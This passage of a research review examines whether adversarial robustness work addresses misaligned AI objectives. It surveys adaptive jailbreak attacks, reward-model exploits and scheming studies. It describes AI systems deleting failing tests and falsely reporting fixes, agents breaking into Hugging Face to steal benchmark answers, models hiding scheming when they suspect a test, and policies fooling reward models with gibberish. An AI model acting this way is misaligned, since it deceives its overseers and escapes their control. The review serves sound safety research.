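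*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provided the clearest evidence that the pattern had continued. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Against adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. In one case, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a fixed list to 96% with an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by automatic judges do not explain the result.

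People were still better attackers than programs. Together, more than 500 participants in an online competition beat the defences in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset. Schwinn and colleagues had doubted that outsiders would keep exposing weak defences once the work took so many resources. Nasr and colleagues did expose them, but many of the team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have far more resources than a typical university group.

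Later work has found much the same. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks and then rebuilds a published jailbreak defence, says that credible safety claims require adaptive evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that defences usually remain somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but it warns against ranking them, because researchers tested them with different budgets and access.

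These results count against particular defences more than against adversarial training in general. Nasr and colleagues compared the failed training-based defences with early image defences that had trained on fixed or weak attacks. Adversarial training made image models meaningfully more robust only when it searched for new attacks as the model changed, and then only against the kinds of attack in the search. A developer who trains a reward model against a list of known exploits should therefore expect a policy to find others, but has a better chance of preventing this by continuing to search for new exploits as the reward model changes.

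One defence kept working after the attacker adapted because it didn't depend on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system in which rules outside the model restrict what an agent can do. In a small preliminary experiment, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. Such rules could also help with misaligned objectives. If the coding assistant cannot edit test files, it cannot delete a failing test, whether a planted comment or its own training prompted it to try. The assistant could still write code that recognizes the test inputs, because that requires only the permissions it needs for honest work.

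### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high score

Carlini advised alignment researchers to find a problem that doesn't include adversarial examples. Some of them believe they have found one, and illustrate it with the example of an AI whose only task is to make diamonds.

Suppose its developers build the AI in two parts. An actor proposes plans, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. The actor's sole aim is to find the plan with the highest score. If $D(p)$ is the number of diamonds that plan $p$ would really produce and $e(p)$ is the grader's error, the actor looks for

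$$p^{*}=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{p}\;\bigl[D(p)+e(p)\bigr]$$

To this actor, a plan that makes the grader overestimate by a million diamonds is worth as much as one that makes a million more diamonds. The developers have therefore built an actor that searches for the grader's errors, which are adversarial examples.

Even an actor with no ability to deceive would run into this problem, because whoever picks the best-looking option tends to pick one that looks better than it is. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. If all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking of three plans will be overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9.

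That increase is too slow to ruin a diamond factory. The design argument also assumes that a few plans have errors far larger than any real difference in diamonds. For instance, the grader might be a simulation of wise people who spend thousands of years studying each plan. One possible plan may contain a message that manipulates these people into writing down an enormous number. An actor much cleverer than they are would find that plan if it searched widely enough. Proponents expect the same problem with goals as simple as planting flowers, so they blame the design rather than the complexity of human values.

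The alternative is an AI that wants diamonds. It also has to predict the results of its plans and will sometimes be wrong, but it has no reason to look for plans that exploit its own mistakes. It can foresee that merely convincing itself it has diamonds would leave it with fewer of them. Similarly, someone who wants to eat well may choose a bad restaurant, but he doesn't search for the menu that would most distort his judgment.

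On this view, a goal does not have to give the right answer in every imaginable situation. A desire for diamonds might consist of thousands of learned habits, such as picking up a diamond when one is nearby, and an AI that lacked a few of them would still make diamonds. By contrast, a single badly overrated plan is enough to make a grader under attack fail.

The argument is about the finished AI's goals. Developers may still use a grader in training, for example to reward a pretrained model whenever it collects a real diamond, as long as the model's learned goal is to get diamonds rather than reward.

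### Instilling the right goal

Critics agree that an AI with the right goal would not attack its own judgment, but they doubt that developers can reliably produce such an AI. During training, developers might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the AI for making it, so that the AI comes to value pictures. Even if they reward it only for real diamonds, the AI might misgeneralize, come to value any pretty, transparent rock, and later cover the planet in quartz. In both cases the AI would put all its ability into pursuing the wrong goal, without trying to fool a grader.

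The critics conclude that giving an AI exactly the intended goal is no more realistic than building a perfect overseer. They add that an overseer only has to be good enough that the AI it oversees can't exploit its remaining errors.

Defenders of the design argument answer that imperfections matter less in a goal than in a grader. An AI with a slightly incomplete desire for diamonds still makes diamonds, while an actor that wants high scores will seek out whatever its grader gets wrong. They add that developers can instil the wrong motivation under either design, but an actor trained to satisfy a grader can also exploit the grader's errors.

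The critics accept that a missing habit or two would do little harm, but they argue that a desire for pictures of diamonds is a different desire from a desire for diamonds, not a slightly incomplete version of it. They also don't think that counting the sources of error settles which design is safer, because two small errors can be better than one large one and nobody has measured how large the errors are.

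The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what developers should do during training. If the aim is to instil a goal, the grader has to be right only about what the AI does in training, not about every possible plan. This reduces the robustness developers need, but by less than it first appears, because reinforcement learning changes what the AI does. Once deleting a failing test has earned the coding assistant a reward, a growing share of its training will reward the wrong behaviour, even if the assistant doesn't want high scores. Developers who follow the design argument would still benefit from graders that are hard to exploit, even if they no longer need perfect ones.

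### The failures that remain

Other sceptics object to adversarial training itself. They see it mainly as a way to make systems more capable, because it reduces errors, which developers would want any training to do.

In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers ordinary performance. Bunzel found that robust models were, on average, 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the benchmark. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The objection that robustness research makes models more capable may still be right about language models, whose failures under attack are often simple misunderstandings. But a method that makes a model more capable can also make it safer, so the objection matters most to people who think AI is already advancing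 too quickly.

The sceptics also argue that fixing every visible error leaves only invisible ones. Suppose a model has 100 ways to fail and its developers' search can find 90 of them. After they train those 90 away, the search finds nothing, just as it would for a model with no failures. This happened with the KataGo program that never lost to its old adversary but often lost to a slight variation on it. Because training against one kind of attack gives little protection against others, some sceptics conjecture that adversarial training also creates new failures while it removes old ones.

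They accept that a strong enough adversary, searching widely enough, might eventually leave very little to exploit. The objection is therefore weakest where developers can keep widening the search and recognize the failures it finds. But if an assistant's flawed work looks good to everyone who checks it, the search can find the same flaw repeatedly without anyone marking it as an error.

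## The case that the two problems have diverged

Some researchers conclude from failures like this that robustness and misaligned objectives, which looked closely related in 2016, are now different kinds of problem. They can accept that robustness research does well at protecting models from bad inputs, but they argue that this doesn't address a misaligned objective, because the objective is not a bad input.

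### Robustly wrong

Under reward misspecification, the trainer cannot put the correct answer $y$ into the min-max formula and has to use $\tilde{y}$, the answer that the grader rewards. If training works perfectly, so that the loss is zero for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, the model answers $\tilde{y}$ everywhere, including where the grader is wrong and $\tilde{y}$ differs from $y$.

Suppose developers grade the coding assistant only on whether the tests pass. They search for projects in which it fails to earn the reward, perhaps because the tests have an unfamiliar format or a planted comment distracts it, and they train it on those projects. At first the assistant deletes failing tests in ordinary projects and fails in unusual ones. After the training, it would score higher on a robustness benchmark because it can make the tests pass in any project, but it would do so by deleting them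 wherever an honest repair is hard.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered pictures so that people would read a different digit, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, but kept each change small enough that a robust network's label would stay the same. One defended network was mathematically guaranteed to give 87% of test pictures their original label after any change of that size. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the pictures altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. People saw a new digit in 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones, so the network disagreed with people about as often as the right answer had changed. More robust networks disagreed with people more often.

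The trainer could avoid this by choosing $\mathcal{S}$ so that no allowed change alters the right answer, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that this is as hard as the original problem. If the trainer had a measure of distance that always put pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits, they could label any picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, and would not need the network.

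Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to say which part of a model's error robustness training can reach. They divide error into variance, which differs from one run to the next, and bias, which is consistent. They then split the bias again:

$$\text{Bias}=\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first term is how far the model's average behaviour departs from the training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Adversarial training can reduce variance and the first term, but not the second. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second will account for most of the error as models become more capable and the other parts shrink. This is a forecast, since they believe the tasks they used had no serious misspecification.

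The argument does not cover goal misgeneralization, because there the developers can know the right answer. They lack a training situation in which the wrong goal leads to a wrong answer, and adversarial search is a way to find such situations.

A wrong grader can also be corrected. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in a reward model, then having the user review what they found and add it to the feedback. The user would supply the correct answers for the cases the search found. The paper warned that this might take more data than people could practically provide. The method would also fail where the user cannot tell good work from bad, which is where the missing-answer argument is strongest.

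Paul Christiano separated the two problems formally in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can keep retraining on whatever comes up before anything irreversible happens. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to fall short of a perfectly aligned system by no more than a constant times

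$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. With a perfect objective, ordinary training achieves this rate for simple (convex) losses, and Christiano expects something close to it for neural networks. Rare failures do little harm in this setting, so the main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective. Some alignment researchers add that exploitable errors in a reward model then mostly create extra work, because people can label each exploit as it appears, provided the policy cannot fool them too.

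Christiano did not think the separation would last, however. He expected a good objective to look much like a good specification for adversarial training, because defining one probably requires a way of "knowing what the model knows". Such a method would also help catch a model that behaves treacherously.

### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) sorts risks by source. Safety covers accidental or unintended behaviour, such as wrong medical advice from a model with gaps in its training data, while security covers deliberate attempts to exploit a system. By this division, jailbreaks are a security problem and misaligned objectives are a safety problem.

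The case for robustness research has broadened towards security. O'Gara (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, noted that alignment researchers had mostly discussed robustness as a help to oversight, and added that it could stop people from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to make models hard to jailbreak, whether or not the work improves their objectives.

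Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). A companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), called for finding inputs on which models commit competent violations, meaning that they skilfully pursue an undesirable goal, as opposed to hallucinating, misunderstanding or getting lost during a harmless task. There is no sharp line, but one sign of competence is that the model's actions serve the same goal at several points in time or in several versions of a situation. Most jailbreak research uses a weaker standard, under which an attack succeeds if the model complies instead of refusing. Open Philanthropy chose the stricter standard because it expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made their models more capable. It also pointed applicants to Ziegler's advice that future robustness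 projects choose tasks in which a catastrophe requires competence.

The guide also preferred violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them. Applied to the coding assistant, the two distinctions give four cases:

| | An attacker causes it | Nobody asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent violation** | A jailbroken assistant writes ransomware, tests it and fixes the bugs | The assistant deletes a failing test and reports that the bug is fixed |
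| **Mistake** | A planted string of nonsense makes the assistant abandon its task | The assistant misreads a bug report and edits the wrong file |

When a classifier labels an altered image of a cat as guacamole, it is making a mistake that an attacker caused. A system with a misaligned objective commits violations competently and without anyone requesting them, so the two failures differ in both competence and cause. A jailbroken agent also commits violations competently, but an attacker causes them, as with the classifier's mistake.

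AI agents have already committed competent violations that no one requested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to steal solutions to a benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents working together for days to get cheats accepted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organization METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Fixing the security hole would not answer either question.

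Hägele and colleagues give some reason to doubt that mistakes will fade. They gave models the same question or task many times, at least 30 in most experiments, and measured what share of the error came from variation between attempts. That share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Models may therefore keep making mistakes that serve no goal when tasks are long.

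This weakens the funder's expectation less than it might seem. A growing share of a shrinking total can still mean fewer mistakes. An inconsistent assistant can also be competent. One that deletes the tests in half of its attempts would count as inconsistent even if it deleted them skilfully each time.

The criterion of competent violation fits policies better than graders. A reward model that overrates an answer has only made a mistake, but a policy trained against it can learn to exploit that mistake competently. Funders who ignored graders' mistakes because they were not competent violations would miss the problem that worried FAR.AI most.

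### When the failure hides

A model with a hidden objective might behave differently because it suspects a test, whereas a robust image classifier does not. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. A model that schemes consistently pursues goals its developers did not intend and knows enough about its own situation to act on that knowledge.

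Training against scheming may stop a model from scheming or teach it to hide its misalignment better, and the two outcomes look the same from outside. Apollo Research contrasts this with vulnerability to jailbreaks, which a model does not try to conceal. After the training Apollo studied, models took covert actions much less often, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so the drop alone cannot show which outcome occurred. Apollo wants any such training to work in situations far from those it covered, whether or not the model suspects a test, and on models that already have a misaligned goal.

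Training against scheming could fail without anyone building a malicious AI. The AI could be like a stock trader whose boss tells him to obey the law but pays and promotes him for profit, when the most profitable strategies are illegal. Under enough pressure, the trader learns to break the law where he is least likely to get caught. Developers create a similar conflict when they train an AI to solve hard problems but forbid some of the most effective means. Training a model to refuse requests for ransomware is easier in this respect, because little else in its work rewards it for writing ransomware.

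The firm might hold a legal workshop that covers too few situations. Robustness researchers know this failure well. For example, early training against jailbreaks often failed when the user switched to another language. Searching more widely for failures would help, and even narrow training does some good.

The trader's employer might also hold a good workshop in his first week and then spend years paying him for profit. A model could lose what it learned about scheming in the same way if its developers then do a lot of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. This involves no unusual input, so the remedy is to change what the later training rewards.

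If the firm's compliance software flags only large trades, the trader can split his into small ones. A reward model that scores scheming may have similar gaps. For example, an AI that writes market reports might learn that readers like precise figures and that the reward model catches only impossible ones, and so invent plausible ones. This is the grader problem again, and hardening the reward model directly responds to it.

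A model that already has a misaligned goal and recognizes that it is being trained might behave well until training ends, which is called deceptive alignment. A search for failures could still catch such a model by convincingly imitating the conditions after training, as Ziegler suggested. But the better the model is at spotting imitations, the weaker its good behaviour is as evidence. Deceptive alignment is the strongest case for divergence, but it also assumes the most capable model.

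A milder form of the argument doesn't assume that the model has a long-term plan. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies models that do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Such a model can behave just like an aligned one while it is being graded, so punishing bad behaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

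They found a way to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that graders reward some feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops, and that the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. They then measured

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

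where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's code shows the feature rather than its opposite, $G$ is what the copy believes the grader rewards and $D$ what it believes the developer prefers. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 1, one that always sides with the developer has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In honesty tests, which belief the model had acquired affected a late version's behaviour far more than an early version's. In a model that Redwood Research deliberately trained to hack its reward, the gap for one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results make the worry more credible, but they also show that researchers can sometimes detect differences behind identical behaviour. The test may be harder to apply to a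 model that doubts the documents.

Reward hacking alone does not reveal such a motive. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might mark every difficult test to be skipped out of a narrow habit, without representing the grader at all.

### What both kinds of violation reveal

Open Philanthropy distinguished safety from security but put jailbreaks and unprompted violations in the same research area, because studying both "sheds light on how well today's alignment techniques work for instilling rules and values". In both cases, the model broke a rule its developers had tried to train into it. If a fictional setting is enough to make the coding assistant write ransomware, its developers have less reason to trust that it has learned never to tamper with tests.

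Open Philanthropy was much less hopeful about adversarial training, the standard technique. It wrote that adversarial training had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals, and it invited proposals for alternatives. One can therefore think the two problems are related and still doubt that the best-known solution to one will solve the other.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, goes further and calls a jailbreak a case of goal misgeneralization. It argues that no trainer rewarded a recipe for nerve gas and the model can tell that such a recipe is harmful, so the model must have learned something narrower than the intended rule. Commenters objected that a model can be fooled without having bad values, since one that believes a user's false story may be making a reasonable moral decision on false information.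 That objection applies to jailbreaks that deceive the model about the facts, but not to those that change only the format or language of a plainly harmful request.

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) also joins the two problems. It treats a trained model as having an implicit reward $r$, and compares the reward of a harmless response $y^{+}$ to a prompt $x$ with that of a harmful one $y^{-}$:

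$$\text{ReGap}(x)=r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})$$

A value near or below zero marks a prompt on which the reward is misspecified, and the paper identifies this as the main cause of jailbreaks. But the people labelling the responses know that the harmless one is better, so the correct answer is available. The result links jailbreaks to badly learned rewards but does not address what to do when the developers' own standard is wrong.

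### The questions in dispute

The three views disagree about several matters of fact, most of which researchers can test:

- Does hardening a reward model reduce reward hacking? Supporters of robustness research expect it to. Those who would rather not depend on robustness expect the policy to find other errors, and the missing-answer argument predicts no gain where the people labelling outputs are themselves mistaken.
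- When the grader is a set of tests or a program, do methods from robustness research still help, or do developers mainly need better tests and stricter permissions?
- Does adversarial training for very low failure rates change what a model is trying to do, or does it correct misunderstandings that greater ability would have corrected anyway?
- Can developers find training situations that separate the intended goal from a wrongly learned one before the model meets them in use?
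- Once training has removed every failure that testers can find, has a hidden objective gone, or has the model learned when to conceal it?
- Do jailbreaks and unprompted violations become rarer together? If both come from a weakness in instilling rules, they should. If safety and security have separated, a model could become very hard to jailbreak and still delete the tests.

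## Does hardening a reward model reduce reward hacking?

In experiments so far, hardening a reward model has delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but no method has eliminated it. Researchers can test most directly whether robustness techniques transfer to misaligned objectives by hardening a reward model with adversarial training, training a policy against it, and comparing the result with a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. Most of these experiments used small models, and nearly all relied on another AI model to judge which answers were good.

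### How a policy outruns its reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer a person preferred. They then train a policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those in the labelled pairs, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they called over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose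 at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy improves early on, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors undo that improvement. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so reducing $\beta$ modestly lets the policy move much further before it gets worse. A similar formula, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, described best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted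 results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Random error alone would not make the curve fall. If a score were true quality plus bell-shaped noise, choosing higher scores would still improve quality, though by less than the scores rose. If the noise varied as much as true quality, half of any increase in the score would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the fall to answers unlike the training data. For example, if the longer answer is better in every labelled pair, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

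Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as greater robustness. More training data also helped. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting policy, as developers often do, did not help. The penalty acted like stopping training earlier on the same curve, although this result may depend on the training settings. The policies in these experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for policies that could.

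### Is fresh feedback enough?

Developers might not need to harden a reward model if they could keep it up to date. Some alignment researchers think this is realistic, because developers can retrain the reward model on new exploits as long as people can recognize them and mark them down. The reward model then has to be right only about answers the current policy is likely to write. On this view, poor robustness just means developers need more labels, and larger models should need fewer of them. These researchers also expect the remaining exploits to be fairly harmless, because exploits that make a product worse give its developer a commercial reason to fix them.

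Other researchers doubt that developers could afford enough labels. One label can remove many exploits if the reward model generalizes well from the correction, but otherwise people may have to label most exploits individually, and the number of labels needed could grow exponentially. These researchers expect the problem to become serious when developers train a policy to outperform people, because that takes far more training than bringing out a skill the model already has.

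They also worry that a policy rewarded for an exploit before a correction arrives may develop a lasting tendency to work against its developers, and that later training might only teach it to hide that tendency. They agree that a reward model needs to be accurate only around the current policy, but they think today's reward models are inaccurate even there.

Whether the cost is exponential in theory depends on how people collect the labels. Gao and colleagues considered a policy that covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback for each round. The final gold score would be

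$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

This curve peaks at $d=k\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the peak's height is also proportional to $k$, so ten rounds would allow ten times the improvement of one. This assumes that each new reward model works as well as the first. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

The outlook is much worse when people collect all the labels in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, a policy can improve on its starting point by at most

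$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. Each extra unit of useful divergence takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Doubling the improvement takes roughly the fourth power of the original number, or trillions of comparisons instead of a thousand.

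The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so a label on one answer carries no information about the rest. Real reward models generalize, so they could do better. Aouad and colleagues also trained real reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, and the best score they could reach still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. They left collecting new labels to future work, so their results support the fear that improvement requires exponentially many labels only for a fixed set of labels.

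*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effect of fresh feedback over four rounds of training. In each round, a policy wrote new answers, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared them in place of people, and the researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on the comparisons. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive with every method they tried for combining old and new comparisons, and keeping all the comparisons worked best. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

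Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable approach. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, as in Gao and colleagues' calculation, the policy over-optimized in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds, even though the reward model was learning from new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, so it is not evidence that the policy learned to fool its training. It does show that correcting a reward model may not undo the damage already done to a policy, which supports FAR.AI's advice to return a system to an earlier checkpoint after correcting its helper.

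*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimization also occurs in direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Some researchers had hoped this method would avoid the problem. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

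### Searching for exploits in advance

If a reward model is updated only with fresh human feedback, people correct an exploit only after the policy has found it. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, searches for exploits before the policy finds them. It is hard to recognize an answer that the reward model has overrated without asking a person, so they used a second reward model.

They trained an attacker, which began as an ordinary chatbot, by reinforcement learning. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ the score from the second one, and $T(x)$ the average score that the first gives to ordinary answers to prompt $x$. For an answer $y$, the attacker's reward is

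$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ ensures that the reward in the second case is always lower than in the first. The attacker therefore has to write an answer that the first model scores above average, and then gets more reward by lowering the second model's score. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, which weights the second model's score heavily. When they gave the two scores equal weight, the attack's success rate under a strict test fell from 93% to 16%. One danger of equal weights is that the attacker may find good answers that both models score highly but to different degrees.

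Next, they kept only the answers whose weighted gap between the two scores was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. They paired each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the first model had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as better. No person checks these labels, so the method depends on the assumption that an unusual answer with such a large gap is bad.

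In a test with a gold model, this assumption held only for extreme cases. The gap had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's answers. The rule plays the same role as the "heuristic labeler" in image research, which copies a label from a nearby picture. It also misses answers that both reward models overrate, because they will not pass the filter.

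The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Before testing the defence, they attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer while a judge preferred the ordinary one. The success rate depended on the judge:

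| Reward model under attack | Judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Many of the exploits were crude. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues warned that the same tricks may fool AI judges, which could explain why Llama 405B recognized so few successful attacks on the second model.

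Hardening reduced reward hacking. With real preference data, a policy trained against the hardened reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained in the usual way. This extra margin is useful because in practice developers have no gold score to watch, so they don't know exactly when to stop training. If they did, they would gain little from the method, since the best policy reached during training was only slightly better.

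The method needed about three times as much computing power as ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

It's less clear that the attacker finds the same exploits an ordinary policy would. The researchers trained a policy for three times as long as it took to reach its best performance, then used its answers as attacks. In the experiment with a gold model, about 8% of these attacks succeeded, compared with at least 99% of the attacker's. Most of the over-trained policy's answers were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. Training on crude exploits still delayed hacking, so some of the protection must have carried over. The study did not compare the method with using the same resources to collect fresh human labels,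 the comparison that would most help settle the dispute over fresh feedback.

### Protection against other exploits

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program to resist one trick, but the defence failed against slight variations. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) examines how far protection against some attacks extends to others in reward models and in two kinds of model that rank search results.

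Three of their attacks on reward models edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one. The first added typing errors and misplaced words, the second swapped words using the reward model's gradients, and the third made more natural swaps suggested by another language model. A fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. They trained reward models against typing errors, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences by penalizing a model whenever the altered text scored higher than the original. This penalty required no human labeling, because a typing error or a stray sentence does not make an answer better.

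Training the models against one type of attack, edits or inserted sentences, did not reliably protect them against the other, and sometimes made the search models more vulnerable to it. Protection carried over somewhat more in reward models, where training only on inserted sentences reduced the success rate of typing-error attacks from 93% to 85%. The standard method from image research, which slightly changes the numbers that represent each word inside the model, usually helped less than training on actual edits.

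A combination of four training methods gave the broadest protection. These are the attack success rates for the reward model:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and misplaced words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The success rates remained high partly because the attacks could run for up to 512 steps. Combined training made the first two attacks take nearly three times as many steps on average. The extra steps could matter for a policy with limited training time, even though an attack allowed enough steps would usually still succeed.

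Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against ordinary and hardened reward models. Gemini 3 Flash judged the policy from the hardened model better in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the policies from hardened models also stayed closer to their starting point. The researchers did not track when each policy's true quality began to fall, so this is only indirect evidence of less hacking. The evidence is more convincing because the most strongly hardened reward model produced better policies than the ordinary one even though it predicted held-out preferences less accurately. Better accuracy on ordinary answers therefore cannot explain the whole improvement.

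A policy can still learn to exploit a reward model that resists a standard attack. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. An automated search for strings that raise the score worked very well on a small reward model from one family and failed on a larger one from another. But policies trained against either model earned high rewards while their accuracy on hard mathematics problems stayed below 4%. The policy trained against the small model learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions, while the policy trained against the larger one learned to write a single harmless opening sentence and no mathematics.

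The policy was too small to solve many of these problems, so its low accuracy is weaker evidence than the high rewards it received. Two reward models are also too few to establish a general rule. Still, a developer who relied on the automated search would have trusted a reward model that rewarded empty answers.

A search can also miss whole regions of possible answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark scored nonsense from a trained attacker above GPT-5's reference answers at least 97.6% of the time. Random nonsense scored badly, so the reward model was not rewarding text just for being unfamiliar. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker wrote mostly readable text and was unlikely to find such answers. An ordinary policy is also unlikely to find them, because it starts from readable text and developers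 usually penalize it for moving far from that starting point. The result matters most for long training runs with weak penalties.

### Adding an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate detector, the Auditor, to recognize exploits. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing a score. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a policy that earns reward for high scores and for evading detection.

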